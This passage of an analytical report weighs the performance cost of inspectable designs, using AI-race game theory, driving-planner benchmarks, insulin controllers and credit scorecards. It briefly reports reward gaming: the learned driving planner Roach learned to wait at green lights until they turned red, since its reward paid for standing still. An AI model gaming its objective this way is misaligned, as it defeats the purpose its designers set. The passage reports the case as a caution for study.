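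*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds a "suicide region" in which firms deploy as fast as they can despite a negative expected return, because the second mover has no chance of controlling the technology. It proposes liability, which makes unsafe deployment more expensive, and prize sharing, which makes coming first less valuable. Prize sharing could help a safer but slower design if the size of the market outweighs the threat of liability, as Trout suspects.

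Competition can also slow firms down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that some firms delay to learn from their rivals' experiments. Premature deployment becomes more likely as firms' technologies become more alike.

### The price of a month's delay

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the incentives to race. In the model, three labs each devote half their compute to capability research. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If a common rule set the same research share for all three to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

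Gan defines a hurdle as the reduction in cumulative hazard that makes a lab willing to accept one more month of delay. (Cumulative hazard adds up the monthly risk; a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to about 1.39.) With $N$ labs, the hurdle for each is

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\pi$ the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, and $\kappa$ the advantage from arriving a month earlier. The total of 8.3% a month has three parts:

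- Discounting contributes 0.25%, because a later payoff is worth less.
- The hazard externality contributes 0.5%. A lab that slows down alone reduces only its own third of the hazard, so it demands a larger reduction.
- The contest for the prize contributes 7.5%.

The contest's part is so large mainly because of Gan's calibration, which he calls illustrative. He assumed that racing labs put 50% of their compute into research, calculated that a month of delay would then be worth 8.3%, and attributed to the contest whatever the other two parts didn't explain. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the hurdle falls to 1.7% and the contest's part to about 1%.

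In the model, one lab achieves little by slowing down alone. If it slows to the coordinated pace, the others reduce their research only from 50% to 35% of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is 27% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a credible commitment by one firm, because the rival firms in their model respond by slowing down. In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one lab can make the others speed up if the prize is small compared with what every surviving lab keeps.

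In a rough calculation using this calibration, an inspectable design that delays one lab by three months lowers that lab's chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 29%. To break even, the lab would have to cut its own contribution to the cumulative hazard by about 18%, counting any reduction from the three extra months of safety research. This calculation treats the penalty purely as delay. The model does not cover a product that arrives on time but works less well, because the labs' payoff excludes sales to customers.

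Risk compensation appears here too. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 66%. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House accord on AI safety that six companies signed in September 2026. He predicts that the accord won't slow the race because it sets no limit on speed, though its audits could lower risk.

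In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) instead models two firms that can change speed at any time. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability passes a rising safety threshold. Equally capable firms can both pause while they are only slightly above the threshold, but they race once they are far above it. A design that slows a firm down would therefore be easier to sustain early, while a rival would also be willing to pause. Racing remains an equilibrium even when the threshold rises almost as fast as the firms can develop, so faster safety research would not by itself ensure restraint.

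### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play companies competing in an AI race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and based their main analysis on 338. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

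*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same game with language models as players and gives the same step sizes. A safe player therefore moves at two-thirds the speed of an unsafe one. It also earns 1.4 units less per round, receiving 1 instead of 2.4 against a safe opponent and 0.6 instead of 2 against an unsafe one.

A winner who had played Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment. In the planned comparison, there was practically no difference in Unsafe play between the 60% and 90% treatments (Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, was 0.03). Participants' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either.

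The researchers added the 10% treatment later. Unsafe play was more common in that treatment than at 60% (d = 0.34) or 90% (d = 0.32), but both differences were only just significant. One figure caption in the paper states the opposite, but the test statistics and regression coefficients match the direction reported here.

The game's payoffs help explain why even a maximum risk of 90% did not stop people from choosing Unsafe. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe each earn 9 units from the rounds and half the prize, for a total of 59. If one of them instead chooses Unsafe just once, that player has a 10% risk of a setback but otherwise wins the whole prize, for an expected total of 99.

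The opponent's last move was the best predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. In a regression that also included the player's own last move and position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had done so. The title's claim about falling behind has weaker support. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often mainly when both players had just chosen Safe, and this result was significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.11). After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimate was that being ahead went with more Unsafe play. All of these analyses were exploratory. Every participant also faced a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition.

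Pham and colleagues extended the game to between three and five players and found no consistent effect of adding competitors. Their players were language models that could often state the rules but failed to track the state of the race, so the finding is weak evidence against the theoretical results on market size.

If companies copy each other as the participants did, a firm that adopts an inspectable design might encourage its rivals to do the same. But participants could change their minds every round, while a company that has built its product around one architecture can't easily switch. The experiment also kept the one-third speed penalty fixed, so it cannot show how large a penalty people would accept. A smaller penalty might not have helped much, because the prize depended only on who was in front. A player who advanced 1.4 steps per round would still lose every race to an opponent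 who always advanced 1.5.

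## Driving benchmarks: explicit-cost planners against learned planners

Driving researchers have measured the performance penalty whose size the race models assume, because they often run learned planners and planners with hand-written costs on the same benchmark. The results range from a large penalty for hand-written costs to a large advantage, and a good part of that spread comes from how the benchmarks work.

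### Open loop, closed loop and cameras

In an open-loop test, a planner receives a few seconds of recorded driving and outputs the path it would take next. Its error is the distance between that path and the one the human driver took. On nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives, *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) reports an average error of 0.74 metres for a hand-written planner and 0.95 for the learned planner inside UniAD, an end-to-end driving model. *PLAN-S* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.59 for ResWorld, a newer learned model. But on a related measure, a small network whose only input is the car's own motion beats both UniAD and the hand-written planner.

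In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the car along the planner's path and then requests a new plan, so a bad decision affects the situations the planner faces next. nuPlan runs each scenario for 15 seconds and gives the planner a detailed map and the exact position of every other road user. Traffic can be non-reactive, repeating its recorded movements, or reactive. Reactive cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed. Researchers often report results on two sets of scenarios. Val14 has 1,118 scenarios of mostly ordinary driving, and Test14-hard consists of scenarios that are difficult for PDM-Closed, Dauner and colleagues' fifteen-path planner.

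In photorealistic closed-loop tests, the driving system also has to work out from camera images where everything is. One such test, HUGSIM, renders the images from 3D reconstructions of real drives and inserts extra cars that stand in the road, come towards the planner's car or steer at it.

### Results on nuPlan

PDM-Closed builds on IDM. A car that follows the centreline and lets IDM control its speed scores 77.3 out of 100 on Val14 with reactive traffic. PDM-Closed adds a search over fifteen simulated paths, which raises the score to 92.1. It learns nothing from data, so the gain of about 15 points comes from using an explicit score to search over paths.

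These are the scores with reactive traffic, from Look and from Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*:

| Planner | Type | Val14 | Test14-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | 92.1 | 75.2 |
| Lattice planner | Hand-written | 90.4 | 79.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned by imitation | 82.8 | 69.2 |
| Diffusion Planner with rule-based refinement | Hybrid | 92.9 | 82.0 |
| CaRL | Learned by trial and reward | 90.6 | – |
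| CaRL, longer run | Learned by trial and reward | 93.1 | – |

Diffusion Planner is a network that imitates human drivers, generating a path by gradually removing noise from a random one. It scores 89.9 on Val14 with non-reactive traffic but seven points lower when the other cars respond to it, probably because they then do things that no recording contains. With the rule-based refinement, its score in reactive traffic rises above 89.9.

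On Test14-hard, the lattice planner beats the purely learned version by ten points. It samples smooth curves around the route, discards those that would hit something, and picks the one with the lowest cost for comfort, speed, distance from the path and closeness to other cars. Its lead depends on the traffic, and with non-reactive traffic Diffusion Planner scores slightly higher, 76.0 to 75.3.

CaRL's training reward is the share of the route it completes, reduced for faults such as speeding, and a collision ends the episode. After 500 million simulated steps, CaRL came within 1.5 points of PDM-Closed. In a further run, reported in an appendix, Jaeger and colleagues doubled the number of steps and changed the reward to a weighted sum of progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, using the 5:5:4:2 weights from nuPlan's own metric. This version beat PDM-Closed by a point.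 They made both changes at once, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from copying the metric rather than from extra training. They don't recommend this reward in general because it made driving worse in another simulator.

Other learned planners have scored slightly higher. GIGAFLOW, which learned by driving among copies of itself, reached 93.8 with reactive traffic, though it needed about a trillion simulated steps. *TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.2 on Val14 for a planner trained in a similar way.

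The rule-based planner PDM-Lite still beats CaRL, 73 to 64, in a test of dangerous situations on CARLA, a 3D simulator. But PDM-Lite reads the type of each upcoming incident from the simulator and applies a hand-written rule for that type. Jaeger and colleagues doubt that this approach could cover the rare situations of real driving.

They also give an example of how a written objective can go wrong. Roach, an older learned planner, was trained with a reward that summed terms for speed, position and direction. A car standing at a red light earned the full reward for speed, so early in training Roach sometimes learned to wait at green lights until they turned red. An engineer could have read every term of that reward without expecting this behavior.

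### How far nuPlan favours hand-written planners

PDM-Closed scores plans with a function that closely resembles nuPlan's metric, but Look's lattice planner uses a different cost function and still comes within 1.7 points of PDM-Closed on Val14. Copying the metric therefore explains little of the hand-written planners' success, although Look tuned the lattice planner's weights against nuPlan's score on 84 training scenarios.

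The traffic is a bigger concern, because PDM-Closed uses IDM to drive among cars that also use IDM. Those cars keep to the middle of their lanes and respond only to what is directly ahead. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced the cars that interact most with the planner's car by a diffusion model trained on recorded traffic. They tested planners on Test14-hard and on Test14-random, a more ordinary selection:

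| Planner | Random, IDM traffic | Random, learned traffic | Hard, IDM traffic | Hard, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Replay of the human driver | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

PDM-Closed leads Diffusion Planner by two points in ordinary scenarios but trails it by eight in hard ones. It is also less consistent in hard scenarios, scoring above half on every core measure in 47% of them, against 65% for Diffusion Planner.

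The learned traffic is probably more realistic. Its times to collision are distributed much more like those in the recordings, and the cars nudge sideways and give way at junctions as people do. But the traffic model learned from the same kind of recordings as the imitation planners, so the benchmark may now favour them. Even so, one learned planner, RasterModel, lost one to three points. Peng and colleagues did not test CaRL, the lattice planner or the refined Diffusion Planner, so it is unclear whether a better hand-written planner would also fall behind.

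### Replacing only UniAD's planner

nuPlan supplies perfect perception, whereas a planner on the road gets whatever the perception system detects. Look tested how much this matters by running UniAD on HUGSIM with its perception fixed and its planner replaced. UniAD's own planner is a network, followed by a step that pushes the path away from places where UniAD predicts other vehicles. The replacements read the same detected objects, forecasts and road outlines, without a map, and send the same six waypoints to the same controller. Any difference in driving therefore comes from the planner.

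Look built sixteen textbook planners by combining four ways of finding a path with four ways of choosing a trajectory along it. The path is either a reference line along the road or the result of a search (A\*, hybrid A\* or RRT\*) that avoids stationary obstacles. Hybrid A\* and RRT\* also respect the car's turning circle. The trajectory comes from a lattice, a numerical optimiser, a search over speed profiles, or the dynamic window approach, which chooses among the arcs the car could drive next. Look tuned the planners on nuScenes and used them unchanged on HUGSIM.

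HUGSIM multiplies the share of the route completed by an average score for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort. UniAD's planner scored 32.0 out of 100, and the replacements scored as follows:

| Path | Lattice | Optimiser | Speed search | Dynamic window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference line | 34.9 | 35.6 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
| A\* | 35.9 | 33.8 | 26.2 | 35.7 |
| Hybrid A\* | 35.1 | 41.8 | 30.7 | 33.9 |
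| RRT\* | 30.7 | 41.0 | 31.2 | 28.0 |

Nine of the sixteen explicit-cost planners beat the learned planner. Six of those gains exceed two standard errors, as do two of the seven losses. The best planner's gain of 9.7 points, with a standard error of 1.4, is too large to be luck, but it would have been hard to predict which planner would win. The lattice on a reference line had the lowest error on nuScenes and the highest scores on nuPlan. An engineer who chose it based on those results would have gained only 2.8 points on HUGSIM.

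The best planner, hybrid A\* with the optimiser, gained most where a simple rule gives the right answer. With a stationary car in the scene, the score rose from 26.6 to 45.4, and collisions with that car fell from 31 of 80 scenarios to 13. With an oncoming car, the score rose from 12.5 to 30.3. The score did not improve with cars that steer at the planner's car (13.9 before and 12.9 after), because the planner checks its path against UniAD's forecasts, which do not include the turn.

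That last result may not be important. In most scenarios in HUGSIM's hardest tier, other cars steer at the planner's car. Xiong and colleagues found that a car that just accelerates straight ahead scores 22.7 there, higher than any planner that reacts to traffic. Some of those scenarios also begin with vehicles passing through one another.

More cautious driving does not explain the improvement either. The replacement starts more slowly, reaching 2.2 metres per second after one second against UniAD's 3.5. But its gain is smallest (4.0 points) in scenarios where it is much slower than UniAD over the first four seconds, and largest (14.6 points) where the two drive at similar speeds.

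UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the replacement planner completed the route using the same perception, so Look attributes those crashes to UniAD's planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, so the experiment can't separate planning errors from perception errors.

The study covers only one end-to-end model, which dates from 2023. HUGSIM also does not penalise cars for using the oncoming lane. nuPlan does, and the searched paths lost points there for cutting corners. Hybrid A\* with the optimiser scores only 84.0 on nuPlan's Val14 with reactive traffic, eight points below PDM-Closed.

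Newer learned models do better than UniAD on HUGSIM. WA-JEPA scores 44.9 on the same 436 scenarios, 3.1 points above the best replacement, although it scores lower on the second-hardest tier (30.6 against 34.8). Since WA-JEPA doesn't use UniAD's perception, the 3.1-point difference may not come from the planner.

TerraTransfer++, from the driving-software company Applied Intuition, scores 54.7, but under different conditions. It uses the end of the recorded route as its goal, and its training included 300,000 images rendered from HUGSIM's test scenes. Xiong and colleagues also used another version of the benchmark and scored the car's actual motion instead of its planned waypoints. That version doesn't seem easier in general, since UniAD scored only 24.4 on it in their tests.

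### Hand-written and learned costs on NAVSIM

NAVSIM uses real camera images, but the planner commits to a single four-second path, which the benchmark then simulates and scores. Qiu and colleagues call its traffic reactive, but Look calls it non-reactive, as do Peng and colleagues.

PLAN-S adds a cost map to WoTE, a learned planner that scores 256 candidate paths. The map assigns costs to places around the car, and a path loses points for crossing high-cost places. Qiu and colleagues tried a hand-written map and a learned one, with separate layers for moving obstacles, fixed obstacles, off-road areas and suitable lanes. Both versions are best seen as hybrids, because they still choose a path partly by WoTE's learned scores.

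| Scenes | Number | WoTE alone | Hand-written map | Learned map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 990 | 24.2 | 39.3 | 56.5 |
| Medium | 2,961 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 83.6 |
| Easy | 8,196 | 97.0 | 96.7 | 94.6 |
| All | 12,147 | 88.3 | 89.4 | 89.1 |

The hand-written map scores slightly higher overall because easy scenes are so common. On hard scenes the learned map leads by 17 points, mostly by staying on the road more often and making more progress. But a scene counts as hard if WoTE alone scored below 70 on it, so any method that departs from WoTE's choices has a lot to gain on hard scenes and something to lose on easy ones. The learned map's scores differ from WoTE's more than the hand-written map's do, in both directions, so some of its lead may come from making different choices rather than better ones. Picking the better map for each scene would raise the overall score to 91.8, so the two have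 different strengths. Adding them together gave 88.9, less than either alone.

The highest published NAVSIM scores belong to fully learned planners. Xiong and colleagues report 95.5 for TerraTransfer++ on the same test and 95.3 for its nearest rival, DriveZero-Scale; human drivers score 94.8. On navhard, a harder two-stage test, the two models score 59.4 and 57.1. These figures come from Applied Intuition, which developed TerraTransfer++. The hand-written version of PLAN-S is about six points behind on the first test.

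An explicit score did help train the leading planner, a camera-based network. A teacher network, which also learned by driving among copies of itself, proposed sixteen paths for each scene. A fixed procedure then kept the path that did best on collisions, time to collision and progress, assuming that all other road users would hold their speed. The camera-based network learned to produce that path directly, so it makes no such selection when it runs. PDM-Closed makes a similar selection, but at run time. Engineers can still edit the selection rule used in training, but must then retrain the network.

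### The measured penalties

Each penalty in the table is a percentage of the learned planner's result. A negative penalty means the hand-written design did better. All nuPlan rows use reactive traffic.

| Test | Hand-written cost | Learned | Penalty | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, open loop | 0.74 m error | 0.59 m error (ResWorld) | 25% | Measures resemblance to a human driver |
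| nuPlan, Val14 | 92.1 (PDM-Closed) | 93.8 (GIGAFLOW) | 2% | Perfect perception |
| nuPlan, Test14-hard | 79.3 (lattice) | 69.2 (Diffusion Planner) | −15% | No score for CaRL |
| nuPlan-R, random | 90.6 (PDM-Closed) | 88.5 (Diffusion Planner) | −2% | No score for CaRL |
| nuPlan-R, hard | 67.3 (PDM-Closed) | 75.7 (Diffusion Planner) | 11% | No score for the lattice planner |
| CARLA | 73 (PDM-Lite) | 64 (CaRL) | −14% | Rules know what is coming |
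| HUGSIM, same perception | 41.8 (hybrid A\*) | 32.0 (UniAD) | −30% | Best of sixteen against an older model |
| HUGSIM, same scenarios | 41.8 (hybrid A\*) | 44.9 (WA-JEPA) | 7% | Different perception |
| HUGSIM, different versions | 41.8 (hybrid A\*) | 54.7 (TerraTransfer++) | 24% | Not strictly comparable |
| NAVSIM, cost maps | 89.4 (PLAN-S) | 89.1 (PLAN-S) | −0.3% | Both are hybrids |
| NAVSIM, cost maps, hard scenes | 39.3 (PLAN-S) | 56.5 (PLAN-S) | 30% | WoTE's failures define the hard scenes |
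| NAVSIM, leader | 89.4 (PLAN-S) | 95.5 (TerraTransfer++) | 6% | The hand-written version is a hybrid |

The large negative penalties come from comparisons with an older or weaker learned planner, or from hand-written planners with inside information. Against the strongest learned planner in a reasonably fair closed-loop comparison, the hand-written design usually trails by roughly 2% to 11%. Learned planners have improved quickly since 2023, when the hand-written PDM-Closed beat every learned planner on nuPlan.

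The penalty should also be measured with equal computing time, which gives learned planners a further advantage. On the same computer, CaRL takes 14 milliseconds per plan and PDM-Closed takes 104. A car could use the time saved to run a larger network or to check the learned path against explicit rules.

A lower benchmark score can reflect slower rides or more crashes, which are separate terms in the break-even formula. In Val14's reactive traffic, the longer CaRL run beats PDM-Closed on progress (93.6 to 90.3) and comfort. PDM-Closed is slightly better at avoiding at-fault collisions (97.9 to 97.1), a difference of roughly nine scenarios out of 1,118. A robotaxi company that pays for all the harm it causes could reasonably prefer PDM-Closed despite its lower total score.

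## Trials and data comparisons in insulin dosing and credit scoring

Most of the driving benchmarks relied on simulated traffic, which could favour one kind of planner. Researchers in two other fields have compared readable and opaque designs on real people or real records. Insulin trials closely resemble the driving tests because they compare controllers, which set a patient's dose. Credit studies compare scoring models, and a readable scoring model is similar to a readable objective but not identical to it.

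### How a controller chooses a dose

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they must inject or infuse it. Too little insulin leaves their blood glucose high, which damages organs over years, and too much can make it dangerously low within hours. An automated insulin delivery system, or artificial pancreas, connects a glucose sensor to a pump and uses a control algorithm to set the dose. Researchers judge these systems mainly by time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

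Some of these algorithms use model predictive control, the engineering method that LeCun's proposal and PDM-Closed also draw on. The controller predicts the patient's glucose over the next few hours for different series of doses, scores each prediction with a written cost, and delivers the first dose of the cheapest series. When the next sensor reading arrives, it starts again. A simple version of the cost is

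$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{N} w_k\,(\hat g_k - g^*)^2 + \lambda \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} (u_k - u_b)^2$$

Here $\hat g_k$ is the predicted glucose $k$ steps ahead, $g^*$ is the target, $u_k$ is the dose and $u_b$ is the patient's usual background dose. The weight $w_k$ is larger when the prediction falls below the target, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the controller penalises doses far from $u_b$.

In an invented example, the target is 110 mg/dL, $\lambda$ is zero and the controller considers three doses:

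| Dose | Glucose after 2 hours | Glucose after 4 hours | Cost with equal weights | Cost with lows weighted five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 190 | 150 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 2 units | 160 | 110 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 3 units | 130 | 70 | 2,000 | 8,400 |

With equal weights, the controller gives three units of insulin, which lowers the patient's glucose to the bottom of the safe range, but it gives only two when lows are weighted more heavily. A doctor who has never seen the code could have an opinion on whether a weight of five is right.

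### A network trained to copy the controller

In 2023, a team led by Boris Kovatchev at the University of Virginia tested a model predictive controller against a neural network trained to imitate it. BiotechHunter's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes the predictive controller as based on differential equations for human metabolism in diabetes. Its predictions therefore come from a written model too, unlike those of a driving planner that relies on learned perception.

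Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes used each system for 20 hours in a hotel, according to UVA School of Medicine's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024). The comparison covered 18 of those hours. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)* adds that the order was random, that meals and activities stayed the same in both sessions, and that everyone knew which system was running. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of seven randomized trials, give the results:

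| Measure | Explicit controller | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 87.25% | 86.08% |
| Time below range | 1.79% | 1.88% |
| Mean glucose (mg/dL) | 132.3 | 130.0 |
| Computation per dose | 8.3 ms | 1.4 ms |

The gap in time in range is about 13 minutes in 18 hours, or 7 minutes after statistical adjustment. The trial had so few participants that it could have missed a larger gap. If the difference between a person's two sessions had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (a guess, for illustration), the average difference would be uncertain by about 5.5 percentage points either way. According to the registry entry, the pilot was too small to test formally whether the network was no worse.

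Running both designs in the background on identical inputs gives better evidence that they behave alike. Their doses differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour, about 3% of a basal insulin rate of one unit an hour.

The project aimed for this close match, and the team trained the network on about 4.5 million simulated days of the explicit controller at work. Kovatchev explains in *Adding AI Technology to Artificial Pancreas Improves Device Efficiency* that the basic premise was that the two would behave the same way, and that the network's speed was the surprise. Because the network learned to copy the explicit controller, including any mistakes in its objective, the trial could not have shown that a written objective holds performance back. A network that had learned from patients' outcomes might have done better or worse than both.

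The trial did measure the computing time needed to search at run time, which is tiny for insulin dosing. At one dose every five minutes, 8.3 milliseconds is about one part in 36,000 of the time available, whereas PDM-Closed uses most of its 100 milliseconds. Saving this time matters only if the controller has to run on a very small processor. That may well be a real constraint, because UVA wants to put the controller inside the pump.

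A manufacturer can also use imitation to avoid the run-time penalty. Engineers can write an objective, test the resulting controller on patients, and then train a fast network to reproduce its output, much as Applied Intuition used an explicit selection rule to train TerraTransfer++. To change the weight on low blood sugar, they must then simulate new data and retrain the network, but they still have the explicit controller and can check the network against it on any input.

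That check becomes less useful if the network is later adapted to its user, which Kovatchev describes as the next step. An adapted network should sometimes give a different dose from the original controller, and the engineers would then need another way to decide which dose was right.

### Newer learned controllers

UVA has since built AIDANET, a system that can run without the user announcing meals. In *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), six adults spent a week on AIDANET and a week on their usual care. Their glucose was in range 66.4% of the time with AIDANET and 63.3% with usual care, and below range 1.6% of the time with AIDANET and 0.9% with usual care. According to Rodrigues and colleagues, AIDANET's network needs 11 Kb of storage, down from about 3,500 Kb in the previous version.

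*Safety and Feasibility of a Fully Automated Insulin Delivery System* (Moscoso-Vasquez, Ekhlaspour and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial that compared a week on AIDANET with a week on participants' usual commercial systems. Close Concerns' conference newsletter, *ATTD (Advanced Technologies and Treatments in Diabetes) 2026* (2026), says 34 people took part and that average glucose with AIDANET was no worse than with the usual systems, within a margin of 10 mg/dL. Control with AIDANET was better overnight and about the same by day, even though participants did not give themselves insulin for meals.

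These results are good news for patients, but they provide little evidence of how much a readable objective reduces performance, because the comparison changed both the algorithm and the user's workload. AIDANET is also a hybrid that combines safety protections from existing algorithms with a neural network, a meal detector and a module that adapts to the user.

*Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* compared a model predictive controller with a system that uses AI to recognise meals. Time above range was 10.8% lower with the AI system (p = 0.04). Time in range was 9.1% higher, but this could have been chance (p = 0.09). Recognising a meal is closer to perception than to choosing a dose. A controller with a written objective could use the same information, so a gain from better meal detection shouldn't count as a penalty for having a written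 objective.

Learning has improved performance less in tools that only recommend a dose. Rodrigues and colleagues describe two trials in which a calculator that adapted to past meals showed no statistically significant improvement over a standard one. In one trial, users accepted 78.7% of the adaptive calculator's recommendations and 93.5% of the standard calculator's. An opaque design may lose some of its advantage if users ignore recommendations they distrust.

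The review's most dramatic result came from a system that used readable rules. Adults with type 2 diabetes reported their glucose to a voice assistant, which adjusted their insulin using clinician-approved guidelines. After eight weeks, 81% had their glucose under control, compared with 25% of those given standard care. The assistant made 7.3 adjustments per person, while clinicians made 1.6. This difference in frequency probably explains more of the gap in results than the quality of either side's rules.

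None of these trials tested a controller that learned its whole dosing policy by trial and reward. Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025), in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, say safety concerns and inefficient training have slowed the adoption of such controllers in clinics. UVA has instead added a module trained this way to AIDANET, to give insulin early in a meal. UVA School of Medicine's *New UVA Clinical Trial Explores AI-Powered Insulin Delivery for Better Diabetes Care* (2025) announced a trial in which 16 adults would use AIDANET with and without the module. AI Analytics' *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming* lists a follow-up with 50 people, due to finish in April 2027. The follow-up should give a cleaner estimate of what this kind of learning adds, but only as part of a hybrid system.

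### Scorecards and reasons for refusal

Lenders have used readable scoring models for decades. A credit scorecard assigns points for each of a few facts about an applicant, and the lender approves anyone whose total is above a cut-off. Statisticians usually derive the points from a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of repayment from data on past loans.

Suppose a scorecard awards up to 60 points for payment record, 50 for low credit use and 40 for length of credit history, with a cut-off of 100. An applicant gets 35 points because she missed one payment, 10 because she uses 80% of her credit limit, and the full 40 for her twelve-year history. Her total is 85, so the lender refuses her. The main reason is her credit use, which lost her 40 points, followed by the missed payment, which lost her 25.

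In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected applicants the specific, principal reasons for the decision. A lender using a scorecard can find these reasons by subtraction. A lender using an opaque model needs a further method to divide the score among hundreds of inputs, and different methods can produce different lists of reasons. Because the duty concerns the decision, the Act doesn't require a readable model. In the break-even formula, it mostly raises the opaque design's compliance cost rather than its refusal risk. EU law has its own rights to an explanation.

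The scorecard is also only half of the lending decision. If a lender earns $r$ on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $c$ on one that goes bad, it should lend when the probability of repayment $p$ satisfies

$$p\,r > (1-p)\,c, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{c}{r+c}$$

With $r$ at $100 and $c$ at $900, the cut-off is 90%. Anyone can read and edit this objective, whether $p$ comes from a scorecard or a model with 500 inputs. Credit data therefore also measure the performance lost by making the prediction readable. Asking the same of a self-driving car would mean asking for readable perception, which a design with an inspectable objective doesn't need.

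### Is the accuracy gap negligible?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued that models people can read are often as accurate as opaque ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she limits the claim to structured data, meaning tables of meaningful quantities such as missed payments, rather than pixels or sound. When outcomes are noisy, many different models predict about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. Finding a simple model that predicts well takes effort and skill, so a comparison with a carelessly built one exaggerates the accuracy gap. Her group entered a transparent model in a credit-risk competition run by the scoring company FICO and found it about as accurate as the opaque models they compared it with.

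Rudin also objects to explaining an opaque model after the fact. An explanation that matched the model for every applicant would be equivalent to the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong for some applicants.

Even if her claim holds for most datasets, a small gap can be expensive in lending. On $10 billion of one-year loans, a model that reduces losses by 0.1% of the amount lent saves $10 million. Competition can widen the difference, because a rival with the better model will offer good terms to borrowers whom the simple model underrates, leaving the lender that uses the simple model with the borrowers it overrates.

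### Checking an opaque model through a summary

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) provides opposing evidence. It models a lender that builds a scoring function and a regulator with slightly different goals, such as smaller disparities between groups. The regulator can't take in the whole function, so it can either require a model simple enough to read in full or allow a complex one and set conditions on a short summary of it, in this case a linear regression of the scores on a few variables.

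Simplicity gives the regulator full control but makes predictions worse. Blattner and colleagues show that it can be the better policy only if the regulator's ideal function is easier to describe in simple terms than the disagreement between regulator and lender. With squared-error losses, this condition becomes

$$\lVert f_R - \Pi f_R \rVert^2 < \lVert (f_L - f_R) - \Pi (f_L - f_R) \rVert^2$$

where $f_R$ and $f_L$ are the functions that the regulator and the lender would each choose, and $\Pi$ keeps only what the summary can capture. The left side is what a simple model loses. The right side is the part of the disagreement that the summary misses, assuming the regulator knows what the summary ought to look like.

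In a hypothetical case where a few variables capture 80% of the variance in the ideal score, a simple model loses 20%. If the disagreement is 10% as large as that variance and the summary captures half of it, the complex model loses only 5%. The regulator should insist on simplicity only if the disagreement exceeds 40% of the variance, since the complex model would then lose more than the simple one.

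The choice of summary also matters. Standard explanation tools select the variables that best describe the model's average behaviour, while a targeted summary selects those most closely related to the regulator's concern, such as the variables that differ most between groups.

Blattner and colleagues tested this on credit bureau records. Their lender trained boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, on more than 500 variables for over 200,000 borrowers. They then measured how much likelier it was to approve non-minority applicants on data held back from training:

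| Rule for the lender | Approval gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.5 |
| Simple model only | about 3.5 |
| Complex model, general summary | 0.9 |
| Complex model, targeted summary | close to 0 |

The simple model also predicted repayment considerably worse, so the regulator and the lender both preferred the complex model with a condition on its summary. The results were similar for a regulator who wanted scores that would stay reliable in a bad economy.

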